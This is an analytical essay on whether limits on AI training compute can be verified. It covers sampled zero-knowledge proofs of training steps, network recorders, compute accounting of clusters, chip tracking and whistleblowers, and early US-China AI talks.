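Nearly all the cost is for reproducibility and hashing, which the developer pays for throughout the run. The existing hashing routine slows training by 1.6% to 3.3%, so the lower figure in the table depends on an improvement that nobody has demonstrated.

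The $326,000 would pay for a mixture of cheap and expensive challenges:

- 10,000 checks of a single operation at about $12 each;
- 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass at about $60 each;
- 100 checks of six consecutive layers at about $360 each;
- 10 checks of a full step at about $14,000 each.

These prices use the same assumptions as the $950 quadrillion estimate for the whole run, including 90 constraints per multiply-add. A full-step proof then needs 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints and takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. All four prices are calculations because nobody has built the whole system.

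Sampling makes the proof practical by leaving most of the computation unproved. One of the smaller matrix products in the model has about 33.5 million output entries for 2,048 tokens, and the zkVM checks 4,605 of them, or one in 7,300. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their training overhead is about five orders of magnitude below the prevailing estimate for zero-knowledge proofs. This comparison is somewhat misleading because that estimate is for proving the whole computation.

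The table probably underestimates the cost of the genesis proof. It scales the cost down in proportion to the smaller batch, but most of the cost of checking a sampled entry depends on the width of the model's layers, not on the number of examples. The actual cost is probably closer to the $14,000 for a full step.

### How much of a step $14,000 covers

The "full step" covered by the $14,000 proof is one pass over 2,048 tokens, known as a microbatch. Developers normally use "step" to mean processing a whole batch, after which the optimizer updates the weights. A batch of 16 million tokens would take about 7,800 microbatches.

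Proving all 7,800 microbatches at that price would cost about $110 million, more than the training run itself. It would be cheaper to treat the whole batch as one large computation and check 4,605 entries in each of its arrays. Checking most entries would cost the same as before, because each is a sum across the width of a layer, which doesn't depend on the number of tokens in the batch.

The gradients of the weights are the exception. Each entry is a sum over every token in the batch, so checking it takes 16 million multiply-adds instead of 2,048. The model has 126 layers with seven large weight matrices in each, or 882 matrices in total, so the weight gradients alone need

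882 × 4,605 × 16 million × 90 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁵ constraints

At the assumed speed and price, proving one step would cost about $3.2 million. Ten such proofs would cost $32 million instead of the $140,000 in the budget.

The auditor could still limit the amount of computation that must be proved by checking random microbatches from random steps. This would work well against a developer who falsified entire steps, since any microbatch from a false step would expose it. But the weight update depends on the gradient of the whole batch, so a proof about one microbatch can't confirm it. A developer could compute every microbatch honestly and then replace the weights undetected.

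Splitting the gradient into each machine's share and sampling those shares separately might bring the price of checking an update well below $3.2 million. The published cost breakdown doesn't cover this approach or give any figure for the optimizer. Until someone works out those costs, $14,000 is best understood as the price of checking a microbatch.

The hashing estimate is less affected. It also starts from 2,048 tokens, which produce about 35 gigabytes of arrays to hash. A whole batch produces about 270 terabytes, but 16,384 GPUs would share the work, so each would hash around 17 gigabytes. At the assumed speed of 80 to 120 gigabytes per second, this takes roughly 0.2 seconds, compared with nearly five seconds for the whole step, and the GPU can do it alongside the training.

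### What a random sample catches

If a fraction f of the entries in an array are wrong and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance that it misses all the wrong ones is

(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the entries are wrong and the auditor checks 4,605 at random, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is less than one in 10²⁰. This chance rises quickly as the share of wrong entries falls. It is 1% if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, and 63% if 0.01% are. The auditor would miss a single wrong entry among 33.5 million 99.99% of the time. A larger sample can compensate, but it must grow in proportion as the share of wrong entries shrinks. If 0.1% are wrong, the auditor must check about 46,000 entries to bring the chance back to one in 10²⁰.

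Attention gets a weaker check because the usual GPU routine for it never writes its intermediate values to main memory. The developer therefore can't commit to those values, and the zkVM has to redo a much longer calculation for each sampled output, so the design samples only 500 attention outputs per layer. If 1% of a layer's attention outputs deviated, the sampling would miss every deviation about 0.7% of the time.

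The same formula applies to the choice of steps. Suppose that 1% of a run's steps are false and that checking a false step always exposes it. Ten sampled steps catch the fraud with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

while 500 sampled steps catch it about 99% of the time, and 1,000 miss it only about four times in 100,000. The mixed budget includes only ten full-step challenges. Raising the number to 500 would cost about $7 million even at the microbatch price, or 7% of the cost of the run. At $3.2 million each, 500 proofs of whole steps would cost $1.6 billion.

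The 10,000 low-compute challenges partly make up for this. If every operation in 1% of steps is false, about 100 of these challenges will land on false operations, and the developer will almost certainly be caught. But a training step in this model involves about 2,600 large matrix products, counting the backward pass. If the developer falsified only one product in each of those steps, the chance that any challenge would land on a false one would be only about 4%.

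Sampling is weakest against a single false step. In a run of 975,000 steps, 500 samples would have about a 0.05% chance of including that step. A developer needs only one false step to swap in the weights from an undeclared run. The network recorder might capture the new weights as they arrived, but the auditor would still have to select that part of the traffic.

Baker and colleagues' check for abrupt jumps in the weights could close much of this gap. If the developer had to prove that no such jumps occurred between widely spaced checkpoints covering the whole run, a switch to unrelated weights should stand out. A developer who made many small changes would be harder to catch.

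Validity proofs also rely on random checks, but they can catch a single false value because the prover first encodes the computation as polynomials, which spread any error across nearly every point the verifier might pick. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their approach to the PCP theorem, a 1990s result about proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few random places. But that theorem also depends on rewriting the proof so that an error can't stay in one place. Hashing a training record fixes its contents without spreading errors, so random checks can still miss a single false step.

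Their security analysis acknowledges this limit and calls the result "detection-grade" verification. It mentions an upgrade in which recursive proofs would cover every step, but even at $14,000 each, 975,000 proofs would cost nearly $14 billion and would still check only a sample of the entries within each step.

Detection-grade verification may be enough to deter cheating, but it is likely to catch a violation only if the violation affects a substantial part of the run. The auditor therefore has to know the smallest violation that would still be useful to a cheater. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list finding that minimum as an open problem. They argue that claims about total compute need far fewer challenges than claims about procedure or data, because hiding a lot of computation usually requires large changes to the record.

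### Trusting the network recorder

The design relies on the network recorder to rule out phantom computations, so the auditor has to trust the recorder with much of what it would otherwise trust the developer with.

The recorder monitors only the traffic between servers, so there is no independent record of the data that GPUs inside one server exchange under tensor parallelism. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that secure hardware inside future GPUs could hash this internal traffic, but current versions of that hardware lack the interface and the speed to do so.

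Keeping up with the traffic between servers is also difficult, because the auditor's device would have to hash at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second on a link. Auditors could instead use the programmable network cards that some clusters already have, but Nvidia's BlueField-3 can process only about 10 gigabytes per second. Relying on a card's signed records also requires trusting its manufacturer, which rival states might not accept. The team sees the cards as a temporary measure until auditors have their own taps.

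The recorder and the GPUs need different hash functions. Checking that a value belongs to a Merkle root takes about 1,500 constraints with the GPUs' function and 150,000 with the recorder's, but ordinary network hardware can compute only the recorder's function fast enough.

The zkVM must then match the recorded bytes to the numbers in the training computation. Nvidia's communication library arranges those numbers into messages, and the arrangement can change with its settings. Some messages contain partial sums that don't appear in any of the committed arrays. The team proposes a modified version of the library, an extra software layer that produces a standard format, or an official mode from Nvidia. None of these exists yet for this purpose.

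Someone other than the auditor must hold the recorder's secret key, because an auditor with the key could test guesses about the traffic against the hashes. The security analysis also assumes that the developer and the recorder don't collude. This assumption might be reasonable for two companies, but for rival states it is close to assuming what they were trying to verify.

### What the design cannot yet do

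The biggest technical risk is still that nobody has produced a proof of the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this should be possible because the backward pass uses the same basic operations as the forward pass, so the same sets of constraints can check both. The argument is reasonable, but it hasn't been tested, even on a model with a million parameters.

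The constraints have to match each chip's rounding and order of addition exactly, so each type of GPU currently needs its own hand-built set. If a set were slightly wrong, honest developers would fail their audits. The team would like to generate the constraints from a short description of each chip, but it isn't clear how many tests are needed to confirm that such a description is right.

Developers would also need software to turn their training code into a specification. A conversion mistake should be relatively harmless, because it would make an honest run fail rather than let a dishonest one pass.

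The design doesn't cover several common ways of training. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which parts of the network, called experts, process each token, so the developer can't specify every operation in advance. Under the proposed extension, the developer would commit to the router's choices at each step and prove that the router made them correctly. Checking a sampled output would then require checking every expert that contributed to it. Kimi K2 uses eight experts per token.

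Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates its own training data. The developer would have to commit to the random seeds behind each output so that the zkVM could confirm where the data came from. If another trained model scores the outputs, its training must be verified too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that have a fixed rule for success, such as whether a program passes its tests.

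Training across several data centers raises another problem, since different organisations may control the links between them. The auditor would need recorders at every site and a way to combine records from sites whose clocks don't agree.

The team replies that these need extensions to the design, not a new one. It chose dense pre-training as the simplest case and because every later stage builds on a pre-trained model. If a verifier can't check that model, it can't fully check anything made from it. But the gaps matter under existing law, because California's threshold also counts reinforcement learning and other later training by the developer. Even a perfect proof of pre-training wouldn't establish that total.

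Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Their schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems. They consider three the most urgent: writing a fast, repeatable attention routine, matching network traffic to arrays, and proving the backward pass. The first two are engineering problems with clear tests of success. It is hard to predict when the third will be solved, and 36 months seems optimistic when any of the three could cause a long delay.

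### Is zero knowledge worth the price?

An alternative to proving the selected steps is to repeat them in a guarded room. Cankaya makes this "plan A" and treats zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B", to be adopted if they mature and become the better choice. Both plans randomly sample records that the developer has already committed to, so the same sampling mathematics applies and both are equally weak against a single false step.

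Repeating steps in the guarded room costs far less than proving them. A training step on 16,384 GPUs takes a little under five seconds, which costs about $44 at $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating 300 whole steps would cost about $13,000, slightly less than the estimated price of a sampled proof for one microbatch. The room must also be built and staffed, and the parties must agree on whose computers go inside. Still, an auditor with access to such a room could afford to check far more of the run.

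A proof removes the need for the room, and the developer's secrets never pass through a machine supplied by the other side. Between states that would refuse each other's inspectors and equipment, that could justify a large overhead. The advantage is less convincing here because this design still needs an independent recorder on the developer's network.

Cankaya also doubts that verifying total training compute would be enough to prevent covert development. He wants evidence that identifies every computation, so that the verifier can later check how the developer used its chips. The step proofs could provide some of this evidence for a declared training run, but the running total alone could not.

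There has been little other outside response so far. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers held shortly before the paper appeared, mentions the team's work on proving training compute. It describes real-time proofs of inference for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years, but lists the verification of training as a direction for future research.

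One of the paper's authors has since received a grant to work on the theory. The application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), is more cautious than the paper, whose title says that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "is possible". The author writes that the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are secure but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack. In that case, the author expects to map the trade-off between cost and security, and perhaps to prove that some combinations of the two are impossible.

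## Can either model show that no undeclared compute was used?

Disputes, proofs and re-execution in a guarded room all check a run that the developer has declared. A compute limit applies to everything the developer did, whether declared or not. If C stands for a number of operations, then

C(total) = C(recorded) + C(unrecorded)

Verifying the recorded compute establishes only a minimum for the total. To show that the total is below a limit, the verifier also needs an upper bound on the unrecorded compute, which neither challenges nor proofs provide. For example, a developer could secretly train a model for 4 × 10²⁴ operations, commit to the result as its "initial weights", and then prove every step of a further run of 8 × 10²⁴. Every proof would be valid, but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20% over the European threshold of 10²⁵.

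Rollups don't have this problem because the main chain defines the full list of inputs, whereas no such list exists for a company's chips. A rollup's contract holds the previous root and the posted transactions, and a transaction that isn't on the list can't change any balance the contract recognises. Users therefore have no reason to care what other programs the operator runs on its servers.

A regulator could require a company to provide a complete proof tracing a model's weights back to random numbers before releasing the model. Any extra training on those weights would then have to appear in the proof. This would work fairly well for models that companies sell openly, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using an unapproved model in secret, and a company could still use undeclared compute to prepare the training data.

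### A larger run than the declared one

Cryptographic checks are most useful against a developer who understates the size of the declared run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to do this and propose a check that takes little compute for each.

- **A wider model.** The commitment to the initial weights is a Merkle tree whose shape depends on the size of the weight matrices. If the real matrices are wider than the declared ones, the weights sit at different places in the tree, and opening a single weight exposes the mismatch.
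- **A deeper model.** Suppose the developer declares 126 layers but runs 140. The recorded output of layer 126 is then not what the model used to make its predictions, and the gradient recorded there is wrong too, because the real backward pass began 14 layers later. The machines also exchange more data than 126 layers would need. One challenge is enough to reveal any of these discrepancies.
- **More steps.** The auditor only has to compare the number of steps in the public chain with the number that the network tap observed.
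- **More data.** The declared shuffling rule fixes which examples belong in each batch, so the auditor can open randomly chosen inputs and check that they come from the committed dataset.

The number of openings needed for the data check depends on how much the developer is hiding. If it trained on α times as much data as it committed to, a random opening shows committed data with probability 1/α. The chance that Q openings find at least one undeclared example is therefore

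1 − α^(−Q)

Two openings give 99% confidence of catching a tenfold excess. The same confidence takes seven openings for a twofold excess (1 − 2⁻⁷ is 99.2%), 49 for a 10% excess, and 463 for a 1% excess.

The team estimates that checking a compute claim this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for proving 500 to 1,000 full steps.

These checks assume that the extra work leaves traces in the record. A developer could train a wide model while fabricating a consistent record of a narrow one, and the opened weight would match the declared shape. A random opening also can't select a step that the developer never entered in the chain. The data check detects undeclared examples, which don't necessarily imply excess compute, because substituting them for declared ones takes no additional operations.

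Detecting a careful cheater therefore depends mostly on the network tap, which would register too many exchanges or too much traffic. Even a perfect tap, though, covers only the links it is attached to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that further analysis could find cases their less intensive checks miss, and they keep the larger number of challenges as their default.

### Work outside the record

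Training compute can stay out of a run's record in at least four ways, and the law does not treat them all alike.

The developer can start from a model it trained earlier. The compute used to train that model counts toward the total in both the European Union and California. The opening commitment in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design fixes the initial weights but doesn't show where they came from. A planned upgrade would prove that the weights are freshly generated random numbers, but it still needs exact public definitions of the routines that generate them.

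Another model can generate the training data. Generating text takes only a forward pass, which uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²⁴ operations to generate 10 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps the best trillion and discards the rest, the European total includes the compute for all 10 trillion, but the record of the training run contains only the trillion that were kept. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

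A declared model can also learn to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The European total includes the compute used to generate those outputs but not the compute used to train the teacher, so a model could legally stay below 10²⁵ operations after learning from one that took 10²⁶ to train. An international limit with the same exemption would be easy to get around unless the teacher's training run had to be declared separately.

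Finally, the developer can do some of the work at an undeclared site, where it is much less likely to be discovered. The location doesn't affect whether the compute counts under either law.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into three parts: checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules, that known data centers have no undeclared uses, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Challenges and validity proofs help directly only with the first. A rational cheater will choose the route that is least likely to be detected, so if a hidden data center has a 10% chance of discovery, better proofs of the declared run barely improve the overall odds of catching a cheater. Small violations can also add up across the routes, so Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit.

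### Accounting for known chips

A verifier can put a ceiling on undeclared work by starting from the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the procedure, which they and others call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In operations, this is a subtraction:

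C(unrecorded) ≤ capacity − C(verified)

This makes the two blockchain methods useful. They can establish only the minimum number of operations a declared run took, but the verifier needs a reliable minimum to subtract.

Baker and colleagues would count compute rather than another resource because electricity has far too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that searching for them would be much more intrusive.

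A verifier can measure activity in a known cluster with network taps or with sensors that record power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Undeclared work should have at least one of three effects: the declared work will seem unnecessarily slow, the chips will use more power than the declared work needs, or the detailed pattern of the measurements won't match the declared work.

The sensors are simple and can be added to existing chips, but they can only estimate the number of operations from outside. Narrow margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Network taps could cover all communication between chips only if manufacturers redesigned some of the surrounding hardware. An auditor can use the traffic only if it is unencrypted or the developer shares the key.

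The nearest equivalent to a rollup's list of transactions would be a signed log that each chip keeps of everything it runs. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software, might prevent the developer from deleting entries or running anything without logging it. If it worked, little would be left to estimate. However, Baker and colleagues expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be breakable, and design flaws in a chip usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

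### What 30% of a cluster could train

Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. It declares one training run that used 70% of this capacity, and a verifier confirms every step. The remaining 30% is about 13 million chip-hours.

At 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, those hours are enough for

13 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly twice the European threshold and about half the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. It is enough to train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, by the usual formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. At 50% utilization the figure would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, and the chips' peak speed limits it to 4.6 × 10²⁵. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double all of these compute figures.

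To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the verifier would have to account for about 84% of the cluster's capacity if it assumes 40% utilization, and 93.5% if it assumes peak speed. A threshold of 10²⁶ is easier to check because, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the whole cluster could perform only 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

The figure of 70% also depends on how efficiently the declared run used the chips. If the developer reports 40% utilization when the run achieved 50%, the run needed only four-fifths of the chip-hours attributed to it, which frees another six million. At 50% utilization, those hours allow 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a false report of ten percentage points can hide an entire run above the European threshold. A valid proof wouldn't reveal the false report, because it confirms the operations but not how long they took. Timing a few repeated steps on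 the same kind of hardware would reveal it.

Most of the unexplained 30% may be innocent. Chips break down, wait for repairs, run small experiments and serve customers. A power meter can confirm that a chip was idle, but it is much harder to show that a busy chip was answering customers' questions rather than training. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reliably distinguish the two when a government is trying to disguise its activities.

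They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast links within the group but only a very slow link to the outside. At one megabyte per second, a group could still send out 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. But a group helping to train a 200-billion-parameter model would have to send about 400 gigabytes of gradients after each step, which would take more than four and a half days. A group training alone for 90 days could perform only about 4 × 10²³ operations.

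This approach is appealing because the verifier doesn't need to see the code or the customers' data, although somebody has to guard the cables. Progress in distributed training could weaken it, since that research aims to let distant chips work together while exchanging less data.

The margin of error becomes a bigger problem when a country has many clusters. If a country has a million H100s and 5% of their capacity is unexplained for 90 days, that 5% could supply 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. To keep the unexplained part below 10²⁵, the verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the total. A cheater would have to coordinate work across many sites, so not all of this capacity would be usable for one model. Still, a fixed threshold becomes harder to verify as the stock of chips grows, and better algorithms let developers do more with each unexplained chip-hour. Baker and colleagues therefore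 think off-chip sensors are best suited to the early years of an agreement.

### Finding chips nobody declared

Subtraction can reveal undeclared compute only if the verifier knows how many chips there are. Baker et al. and Scher and Thiergart both prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the start of the supply chain is relatively easy to watch. A data center can be hidden underground or underwater, or disguised as something else, and distributed training may allow many small sites to work as one.

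The verifier would record each chip at the factory and then check random samples until the chips are destroyed. Suppose a register lists one million chips and 20,000 of them, enough for the cluster in the example, have gone to a secret site. Each randomly chosen chip has a 2% chance of being missing, so just 228 checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

But sampling from a register can't find chips that never entered it. Chips sold before the agreement would have to be traced afterwards, and a state with its own chip factory could leave some of the output unregistered. Inspectors would therefore need access to factories as well as data centers.

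Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. A stronger proposal is to make chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. This would disable a hidden cluster even if nobody found it, but it would also give whoever issues the licences the power to switch off a rival's data centres.

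The remaining methods depend on people. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Those counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. Real decisions to speak out aren't independent, and nobody knows the true probability, but the calculation shows why a government would keep the group small and carefully vetted. Keeping it that way will become easier as AI takes over more engineering work.

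Baker and colleagues propose formal whistleblower programmes with financial rewards, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between employees and inspectors. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Both methods depend on the cooperation of the inspected state, but intelligence agencies can operate without it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, which is a good precedent for relying on them.

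Satellite images, financial audits and suppliers' records are weaker evidence, but evading them can create new risks for a cheater. For example, a state that built its data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

None of these methods gives the kind of guarantee a validity proof does. A verifier who has tracked chips for a year and heard nothing from whistleblowers or spies can be more confident that no hidden cluster exists, but cannot calculate how much more. If rival states ever agree on a compute limit, their confidence in it will probably depend more on these methods than on the cryptography.

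### Is total compute the right thing to verify?

Cankaya considers total training compute too coarse for the rules that he thinks the United States and China might want:

- developers keep their models' written reasoning readable by humans;
- they report models during and after training;
- they deploy only models on an approved list;
- nobody uses AI for prohibited purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

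Knowing that a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations doesn't help verify any of these, except perhaps the reporting rule. In Cankaya's view, the hardest violation to catch is secretly using an approved model for a prohibited purpose, which involves no forbidden training. He therefore wants evidence about each computation.

The argument for limiting total compute is that it can at least be measured. AI chips are physical objects that come from a small number of factories, and their peak speed is known. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make compute limits their first target because excess compute takes far fewer resources to detect than, for example, forbidden material disguised within a dataset. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on pre-training compute as one of their main examples, partly because laws already refer to training compute and partly because verification divides neatly into finding the chips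 and checking what they do. They would prefer restrictions based on a reviewed argument that a system is safe, but they think the science of AI safety is not yet advanced enough to define such a rule precisely.

The tractability argument is strong for the declared run, where a handful of openings can expose a large excess, but much weaker for an upper bound on everything a developer trained. In the 20,000-chip example, the verifier couldn't dismiss the remaining 30% without learning what those chips were doing, which requires much of the evidence about individual workloads that Cankaya wants. The main exception is a bandwidth limit, which can rule out large training runs without identifying the work.

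A compute total still seems useful for deciding which models to inspect more closely, and an approximate figure is good enough for that. But a total used as the central limit in an agreement between rivals would be nearly as hard to verify as rules that are more informative about what the models can do.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By late 2026 the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but had not announced a compute limit or a way to verify one. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI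 safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

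These early commitments fit Cankaya's argument better than the case for total compute. A rule about human involvement concerns how armed forces use a model, so the number of operations used to train it is irrelevant. Even a complete log of the model's computations might not show whether an officer had seriously considered its advice. Compute accounting could also miss the relevant systems because, as Baker and colleagues note, small models are often sufficient for narrow military tasks.

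An incident channel needs no verification of this kind, and an undefined guardrail can't be verified. Two rivals may be sensible to start with these, but they give little idea of what a verification system would eventually have to measure.

Export controls can both help and hinder verification. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Scher and Thiergart see a benefit in such controls, because concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part in verification. But controls also encourage smuggling and domestic production, and chips from either source would be harder for the United States to count.

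Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification tools must exist before negotiations on a binding agreement begin, and their own design is years from deployment. Scher and Thiergart are less worried about the missing technology, because physical access can often substitute for it. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if the US and Chinese governments opened their data centers to them. No reports from Washington or Shenzhen suggest that either government has offered to do so.
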